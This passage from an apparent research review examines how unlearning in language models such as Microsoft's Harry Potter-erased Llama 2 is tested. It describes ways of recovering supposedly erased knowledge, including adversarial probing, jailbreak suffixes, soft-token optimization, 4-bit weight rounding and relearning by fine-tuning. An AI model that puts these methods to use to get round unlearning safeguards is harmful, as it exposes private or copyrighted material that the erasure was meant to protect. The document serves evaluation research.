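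These results seem to conflict with the Min-K% audit, where the WHP model had low ROUGE-L scores. This may be partly because GPT-4 can accept a correct answer in any wording, while ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one. The audit also did not report a ROUGE-L score for the original model. The prompt format may also have mattered. The trivia prompts that Lynch and colleagues print place Llama 2's special chat markers around the question, and later work found that this format makes the WHP model easier to question.

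### Feigned ignorance and damage to related subjects

Lynch and colleagues also told the models to feign ignorance. In one prompt, they told the model that it knew nothing about Harry Potter and should answer incorrectly. In another, they asked it to respond at random because the user was hiding something from copyright lawyers. Llama 2's familiarity score fell but stayed above that of the WHP model, which hardly changed. Thaker and colleagues got a similar result with their own instruction.

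In their last text-based test, Lynch and colleagues checked for side effects on five subjects close to Harry Potter, which the original benchmarks had not covered. They wrote 45 to 50 items on each subject: English mythology, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the making of the Harry Potter films. The WHP model was less familiar than Llama 2 with four of the five, and they single out its losses on English mythology and the films as significant.

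"Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs" describes the erased model's lower score on English mythology as unintended unlearning, but the knowledge may have been suppressed instead. The paper used a version of the familiarity score, which dropped sharply on Harry Potter even though the model answered trivia questions about as well as before. Whether the knowledge of mythology was removed or suppressed, the model is worse for users who want to write about Merlin.

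### Why one study found a 98% drop and another 77%

The original paper's familiarity scores imply a much larger effect than the one Lynch and colleagues measured. In absolute terms, however, the two falls are almost the same:

| Study | Llama 2 | WHP model | Absolute fall | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Russinovich | 0.290 | 0.007 | 0.28 | 98% |
| Lynch and colleagues | about 0.39 | 0.09 | about 0.30 | 77% |

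Both models scored about 0.1 higher in the second study. Adding 0.1 to both scores greatly reduces the percentage fall, because 0.1 is only about a third of 0.29 but many times larger than 0.007. This would happen if the second study's grader gave both models credit for some completions that revealed nothing about the books.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Thaker and colleagues suggest that the second study's different grading model may account for the discrepancy, citing a message from one of its researchers. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* also tested the original grading instructions on 50 questions and answers, with the smaller GPT-4o mini as the grader, and reports a precision of 0.28 even when only the highest grade counted, so about seven in ten of the answers flagged as revealing were false alarms. GPT-4 may well have been more accurate, but the instructions clearly leave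 much to the grader's judgment.

The lower percentage is therefore not evidence that knowledge came back or that Eldan and Russinovich exaggerated their results. The trivia scores are much better evidence against them.

### If a filter passes, the test does not measure removal

In a study published in March 2024, Thaker and colleagues lowered the familiarity score with a plain instruction. They reasoned that a benchmark can't distinguish suppression from removal if a model with unchanged weights does as well as an unlearned one, and they applied the same reasoning to TOFU. But an instruction had no effect on the TOFU checkpoint, which kept giving the same answers.

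They then tried filtering the checkpoint's output, so that the user got a refusal if a filter judged that an answer concerned an author the model was meant to forget. They asked GPT-4 or an ordinary Llama 2 model whether each answer mentioned anyone on a list of names, trained a small classifier on top of Llama 2, or searched the answer for the names. In a follow-up that October, *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) also searched the question for the names. The first number in each pair is the share of forgotten questions that got a refusal, and the second is the share of retained questions answered correctly.

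| Filter | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.95 / 0.998 | 0.975 / 0.996 | 0.922 / 0.995 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.825 / 0.753 | 0.995 / 0.099 | 0.925 / 0.212 |
| Classifier on Llama 2 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Name search, answer only | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.94 / 1.0 | 0.92 / 1.0 |
| Name search, question and answer | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.997 / 1.0 |

The simplest filter, a text search for authors' full names, worked best. It separated the forget and retain sets almost perfectly because almost every TOFU question or answer contains the full name of the one author it concerns. It failed only on a question-answer pair that gave just a surname. Llama 2 filtered poorly once the list of names grew. On the 5% split, it blocked nearly everything, including about 90% of the answers it should have let through.

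These results show that refusals and correct answers are unreliable measures of removal, but they don't directly discredit forget quality. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical comparison with a retain model. The name search makes the truth ratio impossible to calculate, because the formula divides by the probability of the paraphrased true answers. Most of those answers contain the author's name, so the filter gives them a probability of zero. Getting a high forget quality with the original weights intact took more elaborate methods, such as ULD.

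Thaker and colleagues consider filters a legitimate approach. If people can use a model only through a company's servers, they see only its output, and a filter may protect a private person as well as fine-tuning does. If the weights from before unlearning are already public, neither approach can take the data back. This is the case with Llama 2, because anyone who wants its knowledge of Harry Potter can download Meta's original model. The WHP model can't change that, but it is useful as an experiment in unlearning.

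### Asking TOFU's questions differently

Each TOFU question is about one author, which makes the test easy for a method that only learns to recognize forbidden subjects. Thaker and colleagues therefore put two questions in one prompt, one about an author to be forgotten and one about an author to be kept. For instance, they asked who was born in Astana on a certain date in 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, to be forgotten) and who was born in Accra on a certain date in 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, to be kept).

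A model retrained without Abilov's biography gave a vague, wrong answer to the first question and the right answer to the second. The model trained to say "I don't know" refused to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set, did not flag the prompt, and the model answered both correctly. In general, both methods scored much worse on retained questions when the prompt also contained a forgotten one. Gradient ascent's scores barely changed, though they were lower to begin with. The test needs no trick prompts, and it reveals differences from a retrained model that asking the questions separately can't.

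Format also matters on TOFU. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, Joshi, Saha and Shukla (2024) examined whether models could recall forgotten information when asked for it in a different form, and concluded that reliable tests need a variety of formats.

More recent studies have turned this advice into large sets of questions. *Cascade* (2026) collects 4,400 answers per model by asking each of the 400 questions in the 10% forget set in 11 ways: the original wording, one paraphrase, and three versions each of an indirect question, a prompt with clues or blanks to fill in, and an explicit request for the information. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) extends TOFU to 174 languages, whereas Lynch and colleagues had tested the WHP model in only two besides English. It also contains 52,916 English paraphrases of 25 kinds, from a change of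 tense to a different sentence structure, and translates them into 40 languages.

Trying more prompts makes a model more likely to reveal a fact it was meant to forget, but also more likely to guess it. A prompt with clues may supply part of the answer. Some of TOFU's original questions are also easy to guess. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points to yes-or-no questions such as whether Takashi Nakamura has received international recognition for his works. A model that had never heard of Nakamura would probably answer yes, which is correct. Every reworded question should therefore be put to the retain model too, for comparison.

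### The WHP model depends on the prompt format

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reported that the WHP model behaves differently depending on the prompt's format. Their study was mainly about artificially optimized inputs, but they noticed this in early experiments with ordinary text. When they used Llama 2's chat format and reworded the prompts by hand, the model output all the information they were looking for.

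Microsoft never published complete test data for the WHP model, so Chen and colleagues used a small test set made up of the passages on its download page and 20 prompts with answers that they generated with the original Llama 2 chat model. This at least ensured that the original model could produce the answers. They don't say how many rewordings each prompt needed, and someone who knows the answer can easily give part of it away when rewording a question. Still, the result agrees with the trivia scores, which also came from questions in the chat format.

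When Chen and colleagues used the example prompts from the download page, they also noticed that the model often began its answer with a blank line. They suspect that it had overfitted to a layout in which a blank line separates the prompt from the completion. If so, the erasure works best when the text looks like the material the model was trained on and less well when a user simply talks to it, which would be an odd weakness in a chat model. Two careful audits could also reach different conclusions about the same weights because only one used the chat markers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the WHP model is not a good benchmark for unlearning, despite its popularity.

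### Leakage rates in the LURK study

*Harry Potter is Still Here!* (May 2025) measured how often adversarial prompts drew references to the series out of models that the researchers had unlearned themselves. Their procedure, LURK (Latent UnleaRned Knowledge), started from 250 of Eldan and Russinovich's 300 prompts and the question "Who is Harry Potter?" They recorded the share of prompts that led to at least one correct reference. The table also includes a task vector method, which calculates how fine-tuning on the books changes the weights and then applies the opposite change.

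| Model | Ordinary prompts | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unaltered | 32.7% | not reported |
| Llama 2 7B, WHP method | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, unaltered | 69.7% | not reported |
| Llama 2 13B, WHP method | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, task vector | 29.1% | 79.7% |

The WHP method held up fairly well on the 7B model. Even after probing, only about 21 of the 251 prompts drew out a reference, a much lower rate than the unaltered model's under ordinary prompts. On the 13B model, the number rose to about 134. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* suggests that larger models are better at hiding supposedly unlearned content. A simpler explanation is that the 13B model had learned more to begin with and the erasure did not go far enough. The erased 13B model already produced references on 15.5% of the prompts before any probing.

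The study counts a response as a leak if it mentions something specific to the series that was not in the prompt, even if it does not answer the question. In one example, the prompt was about the Hogwarts houses, and the model connected Hogwarts with Harry Potter and J.K. Rowling without naming the houses. The leak rates therefore measure how often some association with the series came up, not how much of the books a user could recover.

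The table does not give the unaltered models' leak rates under probing, which are needed to show how much protection unlearning still gave. After probing, the 13B model unlearned with the task vector method leaked more often than the unaltered 13B model did under ordinary prompts. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model anything about Harry Potter, so the probing itself must bring out references that ordinary prompts do not. The unaltered models would presumably have leaked more under probing too. The researchers also did not report how often ICLM-7B, their control that had not trained on the books, produced references under the same probing. Without that rate, it is impossible to tell how many of the leaks came from the novels and how many from what any model learns about Harry Potter elsewhere.

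## What tests of activations, optimized inputs and rounded weights found

The WHP model answered trivia questions about as well as the original model, so plain questions were enough to show that some of its knowledge survived. When a model refuses or answers wrongly, anyone who has its weights can test it further without retraining it. They can read its activations (the numbers it computes while answering), search for an unusual input that makes it give the answer, or round the weights and ask again. However, some of these tests can themselves supply the missing knowledge.

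### What probes read from the WHP model

For every token, Llama 2 7B keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, which it updates in each of its 32 layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* is a list of 4,096 weights, *b* is a single number, and *p* is the estimated probability that, for example, option A is correct. The researcher chooses *w* and *b* to fit questions with known answers, then tests the probe on other questions. The language model does not change.

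Lynch and colleagues used their two-option trivia questions to train a linear probe on the activations of each layer in the WHP model and the original Llama 2 chat model. On the easy questions, where the wrong option was something like Garfield, the probes were as accurate for the WHP model as for the original. On the hard questions, where both options came from the books, the WHP probes were noticeably less accurate, though the gap was fairly small. On both sets, the probes for both models were more accurate than Llama 2's own choices of "A" or "B".

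They also tried contrastive probes, which need no answer key for training. Such a probe reads two versions of a question, each asserting a different answer, and gives them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. Training minimizes

[*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂)]² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. Truth satisfies these conditions, but so does any other feature that consistently differs between the two versions. On easy questions, the contrastive probes again performed about equally well on both models, though the WHP results varied more from layer to layer. On hard questions, they barely matched the models' own answers.

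The easy questions are weak evidence of whether a model knows Harry Potter. Other examples include the wrong answers Professor Charles Xavier for the potions teacher and "Goalkeeper" for Harry's position in Quidditch. A model that never trained on Rowling's books could still know Garfield from the comic strip and Xavier from the X-Men. A probe trained on many such questions could learn to reject names from elsewhere, and would then score well on any model that knows popular culture. Testing the probe on new questions does not rule this out, because they have the same kind of wrong answer.

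The hard questions are better, but they may contain a pattern too. In the printed examples, the right answers are Hedwig, Severus Snape and Seeker, and the wrong ones are Errol, Professor McGonagall and Chaser. Most of the right answers are probably better known than the wrong ones, so a probe might do fairly well by picking the more famous option.

To tell whether the probes detect knowledge of the books or rely on shortcuts, Lynch and colleagues would have needed to train the same probes on a model that never saw the books. They did not have this control, and comparing the WHP model with Llama 2 can't replace it because the same shortcuts would work on both. Their probe results agree with the trivia scores but add little to them.

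### An activation test with a retain model

TOFU makes the missing control available. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use a retain model as the baseline for a test that needs no trained probe. Activation patching means running one model while replacing some of its activations with those of another. The test has three steps:

1. Give a question and its answer to a model trained on all the authors, and record the log-probability of the words that state the fact, such as a birthplace.
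2. At one layer, replace the activations that predict those words with the retain model's, and measure how far the log-probability falls. A large fall means that the retain model lacks information that the full model has at this layer.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations.

The second fall divided by the first gives the share of the information that unlearning erased at that layer. If the retain model's activations lower the log-probability by 2.0 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5, the share is 0.25. The final score averages these shares over the layers, giving more weight to layers where the first fall was larger and ignoring those where it was 0.05 or less. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model has no more of it than the retain model.

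The researchers checked the score on models trained without part of the forget set. A small Llama 3 model trained without half of it scored 0.496, and one trained without a tenth scored 0.153. Of 20 measures compared, this one was also the best at separating models that had trained on the forgotten authors from models that had not, scoring 0.971 out of 1. The truth ratio again did well, but a measure of how similar two models' activations are scored only 0.648. Activations can evidently change a lot for reasons unrelated to the facts. All these tests used Llama 3 models, so they support the method but give no result for Llama 2.

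*TULIP* (2026) points out that patching has its own weakness. If the model receiving the activations has already learned the fact, its later layers may complete the fact by themselves. The retain model partly controls for this. If the later layers could produce the answer from any activations, patching in the retain model's activations would cause no fall, and that layer would be left out of the score. *TULIP* addresses the problem more directly by using a receiving model that never learned the fact. Beyond a certain layer, which varies widely between inputs, that model produces the answer as well as one that learned the fact. A successful patch at a late layer therefore doesn't show that the receiving model had stored anything.

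### Whether unlearning changed the weights that store a concept

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found the weights in Llama 2 7B chat that hold a piece of knowledge and checked whether unlearning altered them. Probes and patching instead examine what a model computes.

Each layer of the model contains a block called an MLP, which researchers think stores much of its factual knowledge. The block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

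*o* = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ

The vectors *v* are model weights, so they are the same for every input. The coefficients *m* depend on the text and determine how much each vector contributes. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 of these vectors in each layer, or 352,256 in all. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix gives each token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly the vector promotes it. One vector's highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm", "Vol" and "wand".

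Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for vectors whose top 200 tokens clearly belonged to one concept, and checked the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts did not. This left 105 "concept vectors" in Llama 2, all from layers 12 to 27.

Next, they made the model unlearn these concepts by various methods and compared the vectors before and after. In the table, the first column is the number of top tokens the two versions share, divided by the number that appear in either. The second is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The last two columns are ROUGE-L scores that compare the model's answers after unlearning with its answers before. MEMIT edits MLP weights in four layers, and Needle damages only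 the concept vector.

| Method | Shared top tokens | Cosine similarity | Answers on the concept | Answers on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.347 | 0.377 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.372 | 0.449 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.377 | 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.392 | 0.471 |
| MEMIT (one version) | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.159 | 0.539 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.672 | 0.973 |

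The four fine-tuning methods changed the model's answers a great deal but barely changed the concept vectors. A value of 0.98 means about 198 of the 200 top tokens stayed the same. These methods also changed answers about other concepts nearly as much as answers about the target concept.

Needle destroyed the concept vector, yet the model's answers about the concept stayed closer to the originals than they did after fine-tuning. Much of the knowledge must therefore be somewhere else, either in other vectors or in the attention part of each layer, which moves information between tokens. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a change to the concept vector as necessary but not sufficient for real erasure. They also chose concepts whose vectors are easy to find, and facts stored more diffusely might behave differently.

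An unchanged vector could be useless if the rest of the model no longer uses it. To check, the researchers measured the coefficients of ten concept vectors while the model answered questions. The average was 2.50 in the original Llama 2, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Adding a jailbreak suffix found by automated search raised these to 4.02, 3.51 and 2.92, so the unlearned models then used the vectors more than the original had without a jailbreak. Five of the six kinds of jailbreak raised the coefficients, while the sixth, prompts in less common languages, lowered them. This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning had reduced the model's use of the vectors without disabling them.

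In an earlier paper, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to locate the change that makes unlearning appear to work. They used DPO and gradient difference to make Llama 2 7B chat unlearn ten well-known concepts, then restored one component of the original model at a time, in groups of five neighbouring layers. Their recovery score is 1 if restoring a component makes the model's logits match the original's and 0 if it makes no difference.

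Restoring the stored vectors gave a score below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring the attention outputs in the later layers raised the score above 0.4, and restoring the MLP coefficients in the last two or three layers raised it to at least 0.8. Restoring both the coefficients and the attention outputs gave a peak score above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes how the model retrieves knowledge but does not change the stored knowledge.

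If putting the old stored vectors back does nothing, fine-tuning can't have worked by changing them. The evidence from restoring the coefficients and attention outputs is weaker. These came from the original model while it was answering the same question, so by the last layers they may already contain the answer. *TULIP*'s experiment suggests that a model that never learned the concept might also produce it if given such values. The high recovery scores therefore show where the unlearned model differs from the original, but they don't by themselves show that it still has the knowledge.

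None of these experiments used the WHP model. It was also made by ordinary fine-tuning, so its concept vectors probably changed little, but that is an inference from the results for similar methods.

### Soft tokens and why they fail as an audit

A language model first converts each token into a vector, which in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers. A typed prompt can use only the roughly 32,000 vectors in the vocabulary, but someone with the weights can feed in any vector. A soft token is a vector found by optimization. The software starts from an arbitrary vector, calculates which small change would make the desired output more probable, makes that change and repeats, all without changing the model's weights.

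In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), the original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of a set of Harry Potter questions correctly, and the WHP model answered 3.6% correctly. Optimized inputs raised the WHP model's success rate to as much as 30.9%.

Chen and colleagues showed that soft tokens can produce this appearance of nearly complete recovery even when there is nothing to recover. In their audit, the auditor has a question and the answer the model should have forgotten. The auditor adds soft tokens to the question and optimizes them until the model gives that answer. If unlearning worked, this should take more soft tokens than it does with the TOFU checkpoint.

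They allowed 3,000 optimization steps per attempt, doubled the number of soft tokens after each failure, up to 16, and ran every question five times. The table shows the average number of soft tokens that Llama 2 7B chat needed on TOFU's 10% split.

| Model | Soft tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Never taught the authors | 3.07 |
| TOFU checkpoint | 2.95 |
| "I don't know" training | 3.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.34 |
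| Gradient difference | 3.06 |
| KL minimization | 3.08 |
| NPO | 3.11 |
| NPO with retain loss | 3.15 |
| NPO with KL term | 3.23 |

The standard deviations are all above 3, so differences of a few tenths are not meaningful. No two models differed significantly (the smallest p-value was 0.509). When the researchers allowed 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

The unaltered Llama 2 in the first row had never encountered the invented authors, yet it produced their biographies as easily as the models put through the seven unlearning methods. Because the test gives the same result whether or not a model ever learned a fact, it can't show that the fact survived or that the methods failed.

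Chen and colleagues then tried to make the model output random strings instead of answers to questions. No model could have learned these strings, because they drew each character at random from 94 letters, digits and symbols. One soft token could make the model output a string of 150 characters, and ten could produce strings of more than 400. Some searches failed and had to be restarted, but no string needed more than ten restarts.

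A rough calculation shows why this is possible. A random choice among 94 characters carries about 6.6 bits of information, so a string of 150 carries about 980 bits. A soft token consists of 4,096 numbers, which take up more than 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. Optimization can't use all of those bits, but encoding the string requires only a small fraction of them. The auditor already has the answer, so the search can encode it in the soft token, and the model does little more than decode it.

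Chen and colleagues also tested whether the soft tokens themselves could show which models contained the facts. They trained a classifier to distinguish the tokens made for the unaltered Llama 2 from those made for the TOFU checkpoint. The classifier fit its training examples, but its results on the unlearned models were inconclusive.

Their results for the WHP model are harder to interpret. It needed an average of 4.1 soft tokens in Llama 2's chat format, 4.6 without it and 6.5 when a blank line followed the prompt. They did not report a result for the original Llama 2, because it had written the target answers. They compared the WHP model with Llama 3 instead, which needed 5.6 but presumably also knows Harry Potter. The refutation therefore depends on the results for TOFU and the random strings.

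It applies most clearly to tests that optimize the input toward the correct answer. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes a test that instead searched for inputs that would produce an affirmative reply, without using the true answer. The test drew correct answers to 57% of Harry Potter questions from the original Llama 2 and 50% from the WHP model. These answers had to come from the model, though some may have been lucky guesses. The small difference between the two models fits the trivia results.

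The same paper also measures memorization by compression. If a prompt shorter than a passage can make a model output that passage exactly, the model must be supplying some of it. By this measure, the WHP model retained nearly as much Harry Potter text as the original model. Limiting the prompt's length makes it harder for the search to put the answer in the prompt itself, as a search over soft tokens can.

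### How rounding can undo a small update

Developers often round a model's weights to lower precision, a step called quantization, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Llama 2 7B takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits. Rounding has an advantage over soft tokens as a test of unlearning because it uses no questions, answers or text from the forget set, so it can't add knowledge of that material to the model.

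A simple method rounds each weight *w* in a group to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

*Q*(*w*) = Δ · round(*w* / Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1)

*N* is the number of bits, and max|*w*| is the size of the largest weight in the group. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning lowers another weight from 0.23 to 0.22. The step is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits.

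| | Exact weight | Rounded to 4 bits | Rounded to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0.23125 |
| After unlearning | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.21875 |

The weight has the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning, so rounding has cancelled the update. At 8 bits, the difference remains. If 4-bit rounding cancels the updates to most of the weights, the rounded unlearned model will be close to a rounded copy of the model before unlearning.

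*QUAIL* (2026) states the condition as an update smaller than half a step. This is only a rule of thumb, because even an update that small changes the rounded value if it moves the weight across a rounding boundary. With a step of 0.1, for example, a drop from 0.251 to 0.249 changes the 4-bit value from 0.3 to 0.2. If the updates were 0.01, about one weight in ten would cross a boundary, and rounding would make its change ten times larger. The rounded model therefore keeps part of the unlearning, as larger changes scattered across fewer weights.

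### MUSE and the news and books tasks

The main evidence on rounding comes from *MUSE*, a benchmark that Lee, Huang and colleagues published in July 2024. In one of its two tasks, a model must forget a set of BBC news articles. In the other, it must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from a fan wiki about them.

For each task, MUSE fine-tuned a base model on both the forget set and the retain set to make the target model, where unlearning starts. It fine-tuned another copy on the retain set alone as a control. The news task uses Llama 2 7B, which Meta released before the articles appeared. The books task uses ICLM-7B instead of Llama 2 because its pretraining did not include the novels, so MUSE has a proper control for Harry Potter that was never trained on them.

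MUSE scores models on six criteria:

- **Verbatim memory:** whether the model continues a passage in the original words.
- **Knowledge:** whether it can answer questions about the text.
- **Privacy:** whether someone can tell that it once trained on the text.
- **Utility:** whether it can still answer questions about the retained material.
- **Scale:** whether the method copes with larger forget sets.
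- **Repetition:** whether it copes with several requests in a row.

The first, second and fourth measures are ROUGE scores out of 100. The privacy measure uses Min-K% Prob, and an unlearned model fails it if the forgotten text is still unusually predictable, which shows that the model was trained on it, or if unlearning has made the text unusually unpredictable, which reveals what someone tried to erase.

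Eight unlearning methods did well on verbatim memory and often on knowledge, but most failed on privacy and made the model much less useful. One of them, an adaptation of Eldan and Russinovich's method, cut the verbatim score on the books task from 99.8 to 18.0 but the knowledge score only from 59.4 to 55.7, compared with 28.9 for the control. The model stopped reciting the novels but could still answer questions about them, much like the WHP model. However, the adaptation adjusts the output probabilities as the model runs and leaves out the dictionary, which accounted for most of the original method's effect.

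### What rounding brought back

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (October 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (not the group that developed NPO) rounded the weights of models that had unlearned MUSE's two forget sets. Each pair below gives the score before rounding, then the score after rounding to 4 bits. High scores mean the model still has the material it was meant to forget.

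| Model | News, verbatim (Llama 2) | News, knowledge (Llama 2) | Books, verbatim (ICLM) | Books, knowledge (ICLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, before unlearning | 58.4 / 34.2 | 63.9 / 54.4 | 99.8 / 85.3 | 59.4 / 36.8 |
| Control, never trained on it | 20.8 / 18.5 | 33.1 / 36.0 | 14.3 / 13.6 | 28.9 / 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0 / 25.0 | 28.9 / 50.1 | 0 / 17.9 | 2.9 / 33.7 |
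| Gradient ascent with KL term | 14.1 / 33.8 | 27.1 / 50.9 | 13.0 / 75.6 | 15.1 / 34.6 |
| NPO | 0 / 16.2 | 0 / 25.4 | 0 / 7.0 | 0 / 5.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 / 33.2 | 46.1 / 51.4 | 0.4 / 66.0 | 13.4 / 31.9 |
| NPO with KL term | 16.6 / 34.1 | 36.6 / 53.7 | 12.4 / 70.9 | 13.7 / 34.2 |

The paper's best-known figure is that rounding the weights raised knowledge retention on the books task from 13% to about 89%. This figure measures verbatim memory after unlearning by gradient ascent with a KL term. Before rounding, the unlearned model scored 13.0 and the target 99.8, or 13% retention. After rounding, they scored 75.6 and 85.3, or 89%. Measured against the unrounded target, retention after rounding would be 76%. Another table in the paper lists the unlearned model's score before rounding as 23.8, so retention may have started nearer 24%. The rise is very large on any of these readings,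 but the model tested was ICLM-7B, so this is not a finding about Llama 2's knowledge of Harry Potter.

The news results are for Llama 2. With the same method, rounding raised the knowledge score from 27.1 to 50.9, close to the rounded target's 54.4 and far above the rounded control's 36.0. Rounding can't have taught the model the contents of BBC articles, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights after unlearning. This is stronger evidence of suppression than any of the probe or soft-token results, because the control was also rounded and its score stayed low.

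Averaged over the methods that protect utility, Zhang and colleagues put retention at 21% before rounding to 4 bits and 83% after it, though it varied a good deal by method. Gradient difference on the books task reached a verbatim score of only 17.9, slightly above the control's 13.6. Plain gradient ascent stayed at zero throughout, but it had also reduced the model's utility to zero. For the methods that protect utility, rounding to 8 bits changed the forgetting scores very little, as the worked example would suggest. Two more elaborate 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, restored about as much of the forgotten material on the news task as simple rounding did.

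Later work found the same effect, though not always as strongly. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that unlearned models on the news task retained about 13% of the target's knowledge on average at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit rounding.

### Why small updates may not be the whole explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵, whereas pretraining for Llama 3 8B peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴. Losses that preserve performance on the retain set make the changes even smaller. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that ordinary fine-tuning often makes changes too small to survive 4-bit rounding.

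This explanation is incomplete. The target models learned the forget set through fine-tuning at the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵, for five passes, and unlearning on the books task also took five passes. If rounding erased small updates, it should have removed much of the learning too, but the rounded target still had a verbatim score of 85.3. The 2026 study of loss landscapes suggests a reason for the difference. In its case study, the forgetting loss settled in a narrow basin, where a small disturbance of the weights makes it rise quickly, while the loss on retained text was much flatter. A disturbance of a given size would then harm the forgetting more than the rest of the model.

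Researchers have tried several ways to make unlearning survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁴ and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. For gradient ascent with a KL term on the books task, this lowered the verbatim score after rounding from 75.6 to 16.4. With gradient difference, the same changes reduced the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. *QUAIL* adds a penalty that pushes updates across rounding boundaries. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method that left the model with a knowledge score of 28.8 on the news task after 4-bit rounding. That was 9.4 points higher than before rounding, but below the 36.0 of Zhang and colleagues' rounded control. A later section describes a case where rounding restored no knowledge.

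Passing this test is much weaker evidence of removal than failing it is of remaining knowledge. An update can be large enough to survive rounding and still only suppress the knowledge. For example, the remedy from Abitante and colleagues freezes the original weights and concentrates the unlearning in a small set of added ones. The forgetting survives rounding because the added weights have a large combined effect, but training never changed the original weights, which held the knowledge.

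## What returned when the erased models were trained again

Another way to look for suppressed knowledge is to train an unlearned model further and see what returns. In their February 2024 study, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the WHP model on five-sentence excerpts from the first three Harry Potter novels, using 800 sentences in one experiment and 8,000 in the other, or about 1% and 10% of the whole series. To imitate an attacker without much computing power, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, and they needed only one A6000 card.

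The original Llama 2 chat model received the same extra training as the WHP model, and both models' familiarity scores were then measured with prompts that draw on the entire Harry Potter series. After training on 8,000 sentences, the WHP model scored nearly as high as Llama 2 had before the extra training. The retrained Llama 2 still scored higher, so some effect of the erasure remained.

The training text may have taught the WHP model the answers rather than helped it recover erased knowledge. The familiarity score gives full credit for any name unique to Harry Potter, and 8,000 sentences from the novels must contain Ron, Hermione, Dumbledore and Hogwarts many times. A model that had never been trained on the books would also learn these names from the sentences and begin to use them. Hu, Fu and colleagues make this objection in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) and give "Harry Potter's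 friends are" as an example of a prompt that the training text answers directly.

Lynch and colleagues had no control that had never seen the novels, so their results can't show how much of the rise was recovery.

### Retraining without the answers

In June 2024, Hu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by keeping the answers out of the training text. If a retrained model gives an answer that was not in its new data and that nobody could guess, it must have had the answer already. They call this benign relearning. It is also a practical concern, because someone who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose could accidentally bring back forgotten material.

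In one experiment, the researchers tried to recover the name Hermione Granger. They made their own unlearned model instead of using the WHP model. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on the text of the novels, questions and answers about them, and fan discussions, then applied Eldan and Russinovich's method to make it forget. They then retrained it on one of the novels, with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" deleted. They tested the model on ten questions, written by GPT-4, whose answer is Hermione Granger, such as which Hogwarts student has a Time-Turner, a device for travelling back in time to attend extra classes.

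When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After 400 steps of retraining, it answered "Hermione Granger". After 1,600 steps, it answered "Dolores Umbridge", another character in the series.

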